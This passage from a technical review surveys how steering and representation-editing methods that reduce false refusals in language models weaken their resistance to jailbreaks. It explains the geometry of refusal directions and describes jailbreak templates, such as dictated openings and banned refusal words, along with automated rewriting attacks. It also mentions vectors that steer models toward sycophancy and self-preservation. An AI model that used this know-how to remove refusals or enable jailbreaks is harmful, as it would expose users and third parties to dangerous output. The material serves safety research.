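| | Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +20 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | +4 |

(Goyal and Daumé report fluency as the inverse of perplexity, but their values are negative, so they appear to be perplexity with a minus sign. The table reverses the sign.)

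Neither method caused a statistically significant loss of general ability on any model. The most noticeable change was in Qwen 2.5 7B, where both methods raised perplexity by about 17% from 3.78. The GSM8K scores for Gemma 2 2B are little evidence either way, because the model scored 0% both before and after the edit. It often found the right answer but ignored the required format. Under more lenient grading, the edited and unedited versions did about equally well.

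Editing only one position can still cause large side effects. The supervised steering vector, applied in the same way, lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and raised its perplexity from about 4 to 16.

Both methods also mostly preserved refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. The only significant loss was with ReFT-r1 on Llama 3.2 3B, where safety fell from 95% to 88%. Partial orthogonalisation, whose formula is designed to protect this behaviour, did somewhat better, with no significant loss on any model.

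The smaller differences in this column could be chance, since the margin of error is about 4 points with 100 requests and a safety score near 95%. Wang and colleagues describe JailbreakBench as a set of 100 harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé used it for both training and testing, and it is unclear how they kept the two apart. Any overlap would make the edits look better on this test than they are, but it would not explain why the edits did so much worse once jailbreaks were added to requests from the same set.

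### Safety under jailbreaks

Jailbreaks worked on the unedited models too. A prefix lowered the safety of the unedited Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 55%, and only Llama 3.2 3B stayed above 90%. The table shows the additional effect of the edits.

| Model | Method | Safety before the edit (%) | Safety after (%) | Loss in points | Loss relative to the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReFT-r1 | 55 | 32 | 23 | 42% |
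| | Partial orthogonalisation | 55 | 30 | 25 | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ReFT-r1 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReFT-r1 | 92 | 81 | 11 | 12% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 92 | 83 | 9 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReFT-r1 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |

The paper's text gives losses as percentages of the starting score, while its tables give them in points. For example, jailbreak robustness in Llama 3.1 8B fell by 35% to 55% across the five methods, which is a loss of 19 to 30 points from a starting score of 55. The worst method reduced the score to 25, but a reader who took "55%" to mean 55 points would think it had fallen to zero.

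Relative losses can also make the damage to a safer model look small. ReFT-r1 lowered the safety score of Llama 3.2 3B by only 12%, but it more than doubled the model's harm score, from 8% to 19%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm score rose by about half, from 45% to 68%. The change in Llama 3.2 3B may matter more to a developer who chose that model because it was hard to jailbreak.

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, so the direction of the effect is well supported. The test with plain harmful requests did not reveal this drop. With partial orthogonalisation, three models became slightly safer on plain requests but 9 to 12 points less safe under jailbreaks.

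The size of the loss is less certain than 2,500 prompts would suggest, because the prompts use only 25 different prefixes. If 6 of the 25 went from never working to always working and the other 19 were unaffected, safety would fall by 24 points. The averages therefore don't show whether a model has become slightly weaker against most jailbreaks or defenceless against a few. The prefixes were also not written for the edited models, so an attacker who could experiment on an edited model might do better.

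Goyal and Daumé tested four small models from 2024, none larger than 8 billion parameters because their computing power was limited. The 3-billion-parameter Llama was much more resistant to jailbreaks than the 8-billion-parameter one. Since resistance did not simply rise with size, there is no obvious way to extrapolate from these four models to current large ones.

### Is partial orthogonalisation more balanced?

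Goyal and Daumé conclude that no method is best on every model, but that partial orthogonalisation offers a more balanced trade-off, with moderate gains and smaller losses under jailbreaks. They say ReFT-r1 and the linear probe have the largest gains but also large losses. Averaging each method's changes over the four models gives a rough check of these conclusions.

| Method | Compliance, PHTest | Compliance, OR-Bench hard | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
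|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +17.0 | +24.8 | −2.5 | −18.8 |
| Linear probe | +15.0 | +27.5 | −4.3 | −16.0 |
| ReFT-r1 | +14.5 | +21.3 | −2.3 | −16.8 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +13.3 | +35.0 | +1.8 | −14.0 |
| Supervised steering vector | +9.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 | −12.3 |

The averages support the description of partial orthogonalisation better than that of ReFT-r1, which had only the third-largest gain on PHTest and the fourth-largest on OR-Bench. They also show that jailbreak safety alone is a poor basis for ranking methods. The supervised steering vector lost the least jailbreak safety, but it did little to reduce false refusals on most models. Its smallest loss was on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it had wrecked the model's general ability, and a model that no longer writes sensible answers is less able to write harmful ones.

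The comparison with ReFT-r1 looks different on each model:

- On **Llama 3.1 8B**, the claim of smaller losses fails. Partial orthogonalisation lost 25 points of jailbreak safety and ReFT-r1 lost 23. The gains were not moderate either, since compliance on OR-Bench rose by 57 points, against 5 with ReFT-r1.
- On **Qwen 2.5 7B**, the description fits. Partial orthogonalisation gained 3 points less than ReFT-r1 on each set of pseudo-harmful prompts and lost 6 points less under jailbreaks.
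- On **Llama 3.2 3B**, partial orthogonalisation did as well as ReFT-r1 or better on every measure. This is the clearest case in its favour.
- On **Gemma 2 2B**, it lost 5 points less under jailbreaks but also gained 6 points less on PHTest. On OR-Bench it gained 2 points more.

A smaller loss can simply mean a weaker edit. Goyal and Daumé note that the methods with the largest gains often had the largest losses, and in most of the models, ranking the five methods by PHTest gain gives nearly the same order as ranking them by jailbreak loss. Dividing the loss by the gain is a crude correction for this. On Gemma 2 2B, partial orthogonalisation lost 1.1 points of jailbreak safety for each point gained on PHTest, and ReFT-r1 lost 1.0. On Qwen 2.5 7B, they lost 1.7 and 1.8 points respectively. With this correction, the apparent advantage on these two models almost disappears.

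By the same calculation, partial orthogonalisation does better on Llama 3.1 8B, losing 2.8 points for each point gained, compared with 4.6 for ReFT-r1. It lost more in total but also gained more. When the gain is measured on OR-Bench, partial orthogonalisation does better on all four models, though its perfect score for Llama 3.1 8B may include evasive or useless answers. How much better it looks therefore depends on which collection of harmless prompts a developer cares about, but the loss occurs with either one.

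### Training on refusals made little difference

Goyal and Daumé tested ReFT-r1 with and without harmful requests and refusals in its training examples, and including them made little difference to how much safety the models lost. Across the four models, jailbreak safety fell by an average of 16.8 points with the refusal examples and 17.3 points without them. On plain harmful requests, the average loss was 2.3 points with the examples and 1.0 without.

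| Model | Jailbreak safety, ReFT-r1 trained with refusals | Jailbreak safety, ReFT-r1 trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23 | −27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −18 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −11 | −11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −15 | −15 |

Part of the reason may be that ReFT-r1 adds the same vector to harmful and harmless prompts, so the refusal examples can change the vector's direction but cannot make the edit switch off for harmful requests. The way the researchers chose the strength and position may also have achieved most of what the refusal examples were meant to do, because in both versions a setting scored badly if it made the model comply with plain harmful requests.

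The supervised steering vector is an exception to the general finding that versions trained with and without refusals behave alike. Adding refusals to its training examples mostly made the edit worse. The version trained without refusals raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on OR-Bench by 32 points, while the version trained with them lowered it by 21 points, so the model refused more harmless requests than before the edit. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the severe loss of general knowledge appeared only in the version trained with refusals.

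### Following a passage instead of memory

The loss of robustness seen with refusal also appeared in the second experiment, where Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to follow a passage in the prompt over what they had learned in training. This matters for systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model, because the documents may be more recent than the model's training data.

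The training examples came from NQSwap, a collection of questions with altered passages. The positive examples paired such a passage with the altered answer, and the negative ones paired it with the original answer. For control, the positive examples also included questions without a passage, paired with the original answer.

The tests followed the same three-part scheme. General specificity again covered fluency, MMLU and GSM8K. The control test used questions without a passage to check whether the model could still answer from memory. For the robustness test, the researchers wrote distractor passages by hand that were on a related topic but did not answer the question. For the earlier basketball question, one distractor stated that Kentucky won the championship in 1996. A model asked about 1994 should ignore this and answer "Arkansas".

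The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the desired one, before and after each edit.

| Model | Method | Altered passage, passage's answer | No passage, original answer | Distractor passage, original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReFT-r1 | 35 → 57 | 49 → 43 | 46 → 21 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 35 → 55 | 49 → 46 | 46 → 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ReFT-r1 | 55 → 81 | 42 → 47 | 25 → 1 |
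| | Partial orthogonalisation | 55 → 80 | 42 → 47 | 25 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReFT-r1 | 52 → 65 | 32 → 29 | 22 → 8 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 52 → 67 | 32 → 29 | 22 → 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReFT-r1 | 55 → 63 | 18 → 17 | 14 → 4 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 55 → 63 | 18 → 17 | 14 → 4 |

Both methods made the models follow the altered passages more often, and accuracy without a passage changed by at most 6 points. With a distractor (an irrelevant passage), accuracy fell sharply in every case. Most models lost well over half of their original accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 7B with ReFT-r1 almost never gave the right answer. The same edit had improved its accuracy without a passage by 5 points, so the model still had the knowledge but failed to use it when the distractor was present.

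Goyal and Daumé interpret this to mean that the models became more easily misled by context. That is the most natural reading, but the score records only that the original answer was missing, not whether the model copied a name from the distractor, gave some other wrong answer or phrased a correct answer differently. Reduced fluency may have contributed in one case, because ReFT-r1 raised Qwen's perplexity from 3.8 to 14.8. It cannot explain the general pattern, since partial orthogonalisation caused similar losses while raising perplexity by no more than 0.7 on any model.

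A simpler explanation is that every passage in the training examples contained the answer the model was supposed to give, so a rule of using any passage provided, whether or not it was relevant, fitted all of the examples. In this experiment, the behaviour to be changed and the behaviour to be kept differ only in whether the passage is relevant, so an edit that ignores relevance will damage the second as it improves the first.

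Partial orthogonalisation lost less accuracy with distractors than ReFT-r1 did on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, more on Llama 3.2 3B, and the same amount on Gemma 2 2B.

### What the hidden states suggest

Goyal and Daumé investigated why edits that preserve ordinary refusals weaken resistance to jailbreaks. They compared the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B on harmless prompts, pseudo-harmful prompts, harmful requests, and harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak. They took the last token's hidden state at layer 20 and used principal component analysis to plot each prompt along the two directions of greatest variation.

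Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to the harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. The researchers found the same pattern in the other models. They argue that steering pushes hidden states along a direction that separates harmless from harmful prompts, so it easily makes the model comply with a disguised request that already lies near the harmless ones.

A made-up example shows how this could produce their results. Suppose one number in the hidden state measures how harmful a request looks, the model refuses whenever that number is above 2, and the edit lowers it by 1.5.

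| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0, answers | −1.5, answers |
| Pseudo-harmful | 3, refuses | 1.5, answers |
| Harmful, plain | 6, refuses | 4.5, refuses |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 2.5, refuses | 1, answers |

The edit removes the false refusal and keeps the plain true refusal, so it passes the tests of efficacy and control specificity. But the disguised request was only just above the threshold of 2, and the model now answers it. Changing the edit's strength would not fix this, because any reduction large enough to bring the pseudo-harmful prompt below the threshold also brings the disguised request below it.

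The plot is weaker evidence for this account than an intervention would be, because it shows only two of 3,584 dimensions, and prompts that lie close together in those two may be far apart in others. Llama 3.2 3B gives a reason to suspect that they are. Its disguised requests also lay close to harmless prompts, yet the model scored 92% for safety on them before any edit, so it must have been using some difference that the two plotted directions do not capture well. If an edit left that difference unchanged, it might reduce false refusals without making jailbreaks more effective.

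The explanation also fits the methods that add a vector better than it fits partial orthogonalisation. Unlike addition, ablation changes a hidden state only by the component it already has along the chosen direction. If disguised requests also resemble harmless prompts along that direction, ablation should change both by about the same amount. Yet partial orthogonalisation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's jailbreak safety by 25 points. Perhaps the small component it removed had been just enough to keep the model refusing, or perhaps the model refuses disguised requests partly through the false-refusal direction itself. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by restoring that component only in disguised requests and checking whether the refusals return.

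## Why do edits aimed at one behaviour affect others?

An edit aimed at one behaviour can affect another by moving hidden states along a direction that both behaviours depend on, or by removing a feature that usually accompanies that direction in real prompts. Later layers can also spread the edit's effect, and the other behaviour may depend on directions that the developer did not protect. Some of these explanations follow from algebra and hold for any model, some rest on measurements of particular models, and some are conjecture. Almost all the measurements come from plain steering vectors, which resemble ReFT-r1 more than LoReFT or partial orthogonalisation.

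### Overlap with the refusal direction

Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes a hidden state's component along the refusal direction r̂ by the same amount on every prompt:

r̂ᵀ(h + αv) = r̂ᵀh + α × (length of v) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between v and r̂. Its cosine, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, a vector of length 5 with a cosine of −0.2 is only about 12° from orthogonal to r̂, but adding it with α = 1.5 still lowers the refusal component by 1.5. If the model refuses only when that component is at least 2, a request that started at 3 would fall to 1.5 and the model would comply.

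The argument so far is algebraic, so whether such overlaps occur in practice, and whether they matter, has to be measured. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They used contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means method that compares hidden states on multiple-choice questions with two different answers filled in. Their nine vectors steered towards behaviours such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and an interest in self-preservation, and none was meant to affect refusals.

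The researchers added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests, first in plain wording and then in two simple jailbreak templates. One template dictated the opening sentence of the response, and the other banned apologies and typical refusal words. The attack success rate is the share of requests that produced a harmful response. Depending on the vector, steering raised this rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On plain requests, the change was usually below 15 points.

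The table gives, for each model, the correlation across the nine vectors between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how fast the attack success rate rose with the steering strength.

| Model | Plain requests | Dictated opening | Banned refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
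| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, and those that pointed along it made them less successful. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern held in 17 of 18 cases, the exception being Qwen2.5 3B with a dictated opening.

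With a dictated opening and a strength of 1.5, the fitted line for Qwen2.5 7B implies that attack success will differ by about 19 points between two vectors whose cosines differ by 0.1.

A steering vector's intended behaviour was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. The training examples may explain the LGBTQ result, since offensive statements probably produce some of the same hidden-state features as harmful requests, though this is a guess. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased false refusals.

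Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the fitted lines for jailbroken requests were steeper for larger models. But the four Qwen models show no such trend on plain requests. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so the lines could be steeper because the larger models had longer steering vectors.

They also report that steering barely changed general ability, with differences typically below 5 points. But accuracy on MMLU moved by up to 8.5 points in one of the six models and up to 12.3 in another. In all four Qwen models, the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed identical to one decimal place under every setting listed, which would be surprising if the vectors were active during the test.

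### How much of the damage does the overlap cause?

A correlation does not show that the overlap itself changes safety, so Li and colleagues subtracted from each steering vector its component along r̂, which sets the cosine to zero, and repeated the experiment. The average absolute change in attack success shrank for every model under all three conditions, typically by 15–25%. For Qwen2.5 14B with a dictated opening, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

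The overlap is therefore one cause of the safety changes, but a fairly small one, since about four-fifths of the effect remained after the researchers removed the overlap. This is surprising given the correlations, because in most models the cosine accounts for over 80% of the variation between vectors. If the component along r̂ directly caused the safety changes, removing it should have eliminated most of the effect.

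A vector's cosine with the measured refusal direction probably indicates more than overlap with that one direction. The vector may also overlap with other directions that the model uses to refuse, or later layers may rebuild the refusal component from what is left. Li and colleagues suggest both explanations but do not test them.

The overlap formula also applies to ReFT-r1, because that method adds a fixed vector, but this experiment did not include it. For partial orthogonalisation with λ = 1, overlap with the measured true-refusal vector is zero by construction, so any loss of safety must have another cause.

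### Right angles do not mean independence

Orthogonality describes two directions. It does not describe the prompts, and two orthogonal directions can still rise and fall together across real inputs. Suppose the first number in a hidden state measures how violent a prompt's wording is and the second measures how harmful its aim is. The two axes are at right angles. Here are four invented prompts:

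| Prompt | Hidden state | Sum before the edit | Sum after ablating the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pasta recipe | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Killing a Python process | (3, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| A harmful request in calm language | (2, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| A harmful request in violent language | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |

The correlation between the two numbers is 0.8. The covariance of a hidden state's components along directions a and b is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. This can be large even when a and b are orthogonal (aᵀb = 0). In this example, Σ has 1.25 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the components along the two axes have a covariance of 1. On the same four prompts, the components along another orthogonal pair, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), have a covariance of zero.

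Correlation affects an edit at two stages. The first is when a developer looks for a direction, because correlation between two features can make the direction found for one overlap with the other. If the developer subtracts the average of the two prompts with the mildest wording, (1.5, 2), from the average of the two with the most violent wording, (3.5, 3), the difference is (2, 1). This "violence" vector contains 1 unit of harmful aim for every 2 units of violent wording. Such overlap may also help explain the puzzle in Li and colleagues' results. Their vectors are differences between real hidden states, so a vector with a large refusal component may contain other features that usually accompany refusal.

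Orthogonalisation corrects the direction from (2, 1) back to (1, 0), but correlation can still make the edit affect other behaviours when it runs. Suppose later layers add the two numbers and refuse whenever the sum is above 4.5. Before the edit, the model refuses every prompt except the recipe. Ablating the first number leaves every prompt's second number unchanged, but no sum now exceeds 4.5, so the model answers all four prompts.

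The same edit would have done no harm if the later layers had used only the second number, with a threshold of 2.5. The outcome depends on which numbers those layers use, and training can lead them to use both when the two are correlated. If violent wording predicts harmful aims in the training data, a model can learn to use the wording to detect those aims. False refusals suggest that models do this, and an edit that stops it also removes information they may need for some true refusals.

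The covariance formula follows from algebra, but this last step is conjecture. Partial orthogonalisation constrains the dot product between the two refusal vectors but not their covariance across prompts.

### Later layers mix directions

Two directions that an edit keeps separate at one layer can mix in the next, as the earlier example of a nonlinear neuron showed. Even a linear layer can mix them. If it adds half of the value along the first direction to the value along the second, any change to the first also changes the second.

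Normalisation can also make an edit affect other behaviours, because edits can change the hidden state's length. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each attention and feedforward component first divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), where the second number is the refusal component. Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding (9, 0), which is orthogonal to the refusal direction, changes the state to (12, 4). Its length is now about 12.6, so division gives (0.95, 0.32). The refusal component is still 4 in the residual stream, but the next part of the model receives less than half as much of it as before. Ablation tends to have the opposite effect, because removing part of a hidden state shortens it, which makes the rest larger after division.

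In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether ablating one refusal direction affects another that is orthogonal to it. They started from the usual difference-in-means refusal direction and used gradient descent to find a second direction, at right angles to the first, that also controlled refusals. They then ablated one direction and measured the cosine between the other and the model's hidden states at each layer, using 128 harmful requests.

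In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction lowered the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other direction in later layers. Normalisation cannot explain this fall, because removing an orthogonal component shortens the hidden state and so raises its cosine similarity with the remaining direction. The later layers must have added less of the other direction than they would have without the ablation.

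On this basis they propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating one does not change the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other at any of the layers examined. They added a penalty for such changes to the training objective and found refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B that nearly met the standard. Partial orthogonalisation does not include a check for these changes.

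### Refusal uses more than one direction

Partial orthogonalisation protects one true-refusal vector, but a model may have several ways to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones with up to five dimensions in each of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few orthogonal directions, with no negative weights. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, though larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

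Different directions in a cone could all feed into the same refusal mechanism, so a cone alone does not show that a model has several. The directions that passed the independence test are stronger evidence, because each still reduced refusals by itself, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one. The researchers acknowledge that they trained all the directions on the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct they could be.

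Protecting one of two refusal directions from an edit can leave the other more exposed to it. Suppose a model refuses through two directions, v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0), but the developer knows only about v₁. The false-refusal vector w = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) overlaps equally with both.

1. Full orthogonalisation against v₁ gives (0, 0.6, 0.53).
2. The length of this vector is 0.8, and dividing by it gives w′ = (0, 0.75, 0.66).
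3. The overlap with v₁ is now zero, but the overlap with v₂ has risen from 0.6 to 0.75.
4. A hidden state that lies along v₂ keeps 44% of its v₂ component when the model runs with w′ ablated. With plain ablation of w, it would have kept 64%.

The increase comes from rescaling the shortened vector to unit length. Goyal and Daumé found that ordinary refusals survived partial orthogonalisation but resistance to jailbreaks did not. This pattern would result if models refuse plainly worded requests mainly through v₁ and disguised ones partly through v₂, but that explanation is conjecture because nobody has shown that models work this way.

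Researchers still disagree about how many directions matter. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranks refusal directions by importance and finds that ablation is much less effective when the first is left out. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests, but adding the second soon produced garbled text, and adding the fifth caused no refusals. The paper leaves open whether this reflects the real structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

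Other results suggest that the answer depends on what counts as a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusing because a request is unsafe and because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models, and the choice of direction influenced the reason the model gave. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five-dimensional subspaces failed to capture refusal in general contexts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), how well a difference-in-means direction approximates the way a model refuses depends on the model's architecture and safety training method.

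Two refusal directions can also have different side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference-in-means direction with one they trained with a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts. Ablating either direction removed refusals effectively. But across seven models, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the trained direction. Some of the damage therefore came from the choice of direction rather than from removing refusals.

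### Which parts of the model carry the effect?

If steering vectors feed into the same parts of a model, the angle between them is a poor guide to whether their effects are separate. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal vectors influence the output of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They estimated how much each connection between attention heads, feedforward networks and the output step contributed to the change in the response. They then ran the steered model with all but the most important connections reset to their unsteered values.

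About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, this took 900 of the 8,790 connections above the steered layer.

In the two smaller models, the researchers compared three vectors for the same layer: a difference in means, one trained with a language-modelling loss and one trained on preferences. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90%. The set found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of it.

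Two vectors can therefore point in very different directions and still affect the output through the same mechanism. This may be another reason why subtracting one refusal direction from Li and colleagues' vectors left most of the safety effect in place. It also qualifies the evidence for several refusal mechanisms, because a low cosine similarity between two directions does not show that the model processes them separately.

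Attention computes scores, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and values, which determine what information it takes. Cheng and colleagues blocked the influence of the difference-in-means vector on different parts of the model and measured how much of the vector's steering success this removed, on average over the three models.

| What the researchers blocked | Loss of steering success (%) |
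|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 9 |
| All changes to attention values | 64 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to feedforward inputs | 45 |

Steering acted mostly through the values that attention passes on and little through the attention scores, which set how much weight each token gets. This is partly because the scores for a token add up to 1, so if steering adds the same vector u to the value of every token, the output changes by u whatever the scores are. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, the change is 0.7u + 0.3u = u. Normalisation makes the size of the added vector vary somewhat between tokens, but its direction stays the same.

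Each attention head therefore adds the same extra vector, up to scale, on every prompt, including prompts about cookery or arithmetic, which helps explain the side effects. This argument requires an edit to all tokens, as in this experiment. When an edit changes only one or a few tokens, as in Goyal and Daumé's tests or in LoReFT, its influence depends on how strongly later tokens attend to them, so the attention scores should matter more.

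Cheng and colleagues also checked which output tokens these extra vectors made more likely. Some vectors promoted words related to refusal ("never", "forbidding"), and others promoted words related to harm ("malignant", "subversive"). A "refusal" vector may therefore change both whether the model refuses and how strongly it represents a request as harmful. These effects are hard to separate when the vector was built from harmful requests.

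The study covers only refusal and tests only added vectors, at one layer per model. It does not examine the feedforward networks in detail, although blocking the vector's direct path into them removed almost half of the effect. Ablation and trained ReFT edits could spread through a model quite differently.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Refusal is the behaviour researchers have studied most, but steering other behaviours has side effects too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucinations and away from social bias. They then tested the models on behaviours they had not targeted. A later version of the benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, covers nine "safety perspectives" with 18 datasets.

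The five steering methods were:

- **DIM**, which ablates a difference-in-means direction at all layers.
- **ACE**, which also ablates a difference-in-means direction but sets the component to a reference value instead of zero.
- **CAA**, the multiple-choice method that Li and colleagues used.
- **PCA**, which adds a direction found by principal component analysis.
- **LAT**, which finds a direction in differences between hidden states and adds it at several layers.

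The benchmark does not include partial orthogonalisation or either form of ReFT. DIM, the plain ablation that partial orthogonalisation modifies, is the closest method to partial orthogonalisation, but its aim in the benchmark was to remove refusals altogether.

Siu and colleagues summarise an edit's side effects with a measure they call entanglement, the root mean square of the score changes on all datasets outside the target area. If four such scores change by +3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is √((9 + 16) / 4) = 2.5. Squaring discards the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an equal loss.

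All five methods changed behaviour outside the target area. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, worsened most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals often impaired judgements about everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers by up to 21% to the right or 19% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case.

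The same edit can have different side effects in different models. Removing refusals made Llama 3.1 8B much more willing to endorse toxic statements and worse at moral judgements, but had almost no effect on either in Qwen2.5 7B. So the link between refusal and these behaviours depends on the particular model's hidden states and does not follow from the meaning of the concepts.

For refusals, ablation changed the target much more per unit of entanglement than addition did, as the table shows.

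| Method | Type of edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Ablation | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| DIM | Ablation | – | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| CAA | Addition | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| PCA | Addition | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| LAT | Addition | −0.73 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

Addition methods scored low partly because they changed the target behaviour so little. The ranking also did not hold everywhere, since LAT had the best ratio on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B when the aim was to reduce bias. Still, the result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that ablating a refusal direction does less damage than adding one.

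### Vectors built from harmless data

Keeping harmful material out of the data used to build a vector is not enough to avoid safety problems, as Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Steering Externalities*. They built two kinds of plain steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. The first pushed the model towards compliance and came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The second came from 400 example requests for output in JSON, a standard data format, and had nothing to do with refusals.

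Both edits had their intended effects. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 9% to 6%, from 2% to 0% and from 18% to 1% in the three models, and the share of valid JSON responses rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests. Without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful responses from Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, a large increase compared with its benefit on the harmless set, where it removed the last 2% of refusals. The JSON vector raised the share from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. Under an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers, Llama 2 7B produced harmful responses to 77% of requests when unsteered, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also became more successful, but the researchers tried those on only 50 requests, so a difference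 of 4 percentage points amounts to two requests.

The damage was already large on plainly worded requests, unlike in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. One reason may be that they chose the strength and position of each edit using a method that ruled out settings that obviously weaken refusals.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the response. They found that the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities was largest for the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. Chat models usually begin to refuse or comply in those tokens, with something like "Sorry" or "Sure". A model that has begun to comply tends to continue, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This would explain how a formatting vector can weaken safety, since a response that begins with a curly bracket has already passed the point where a refusal usually appears.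 The divergence was measured directly, but its role in causing the harmful responses is inferred from its timing.

They also report that steering moved the hidden states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, much as jailbreaks did in Goyal and Daumé's plot. At layer 30, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed a line separating the two groups. But the researchers drew that line on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances, so the share crossing a boundary in the full space could be quite different.

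## Can the side effects be removed?

Researchers have removed most of the safety loss that steering vectors cause in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the most thorough attempt, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn which direction to subtract from a steering vector. Both had worked on the earlier audit, in which subtracting the standard refusal direction left about four-fifths of the safety effect in place. Other researchers have matched the hidden states of a safer model, constrained an edit so that it doesn't affect harmless prompts, or split a steering vector into separate concepts. None of these studies tested its correction on representation finetuning.

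### Learning which direction to subtract

Li and Kasneci start with an ordinary steering vector v (not the true-refusal vector that the same letter stood for in partial orthogonalisation). They subtract its component along a learned unit direction r and restore the original length:

v* = (v − rrᵀv) × (length of v) / (length of v − rrᵀv)

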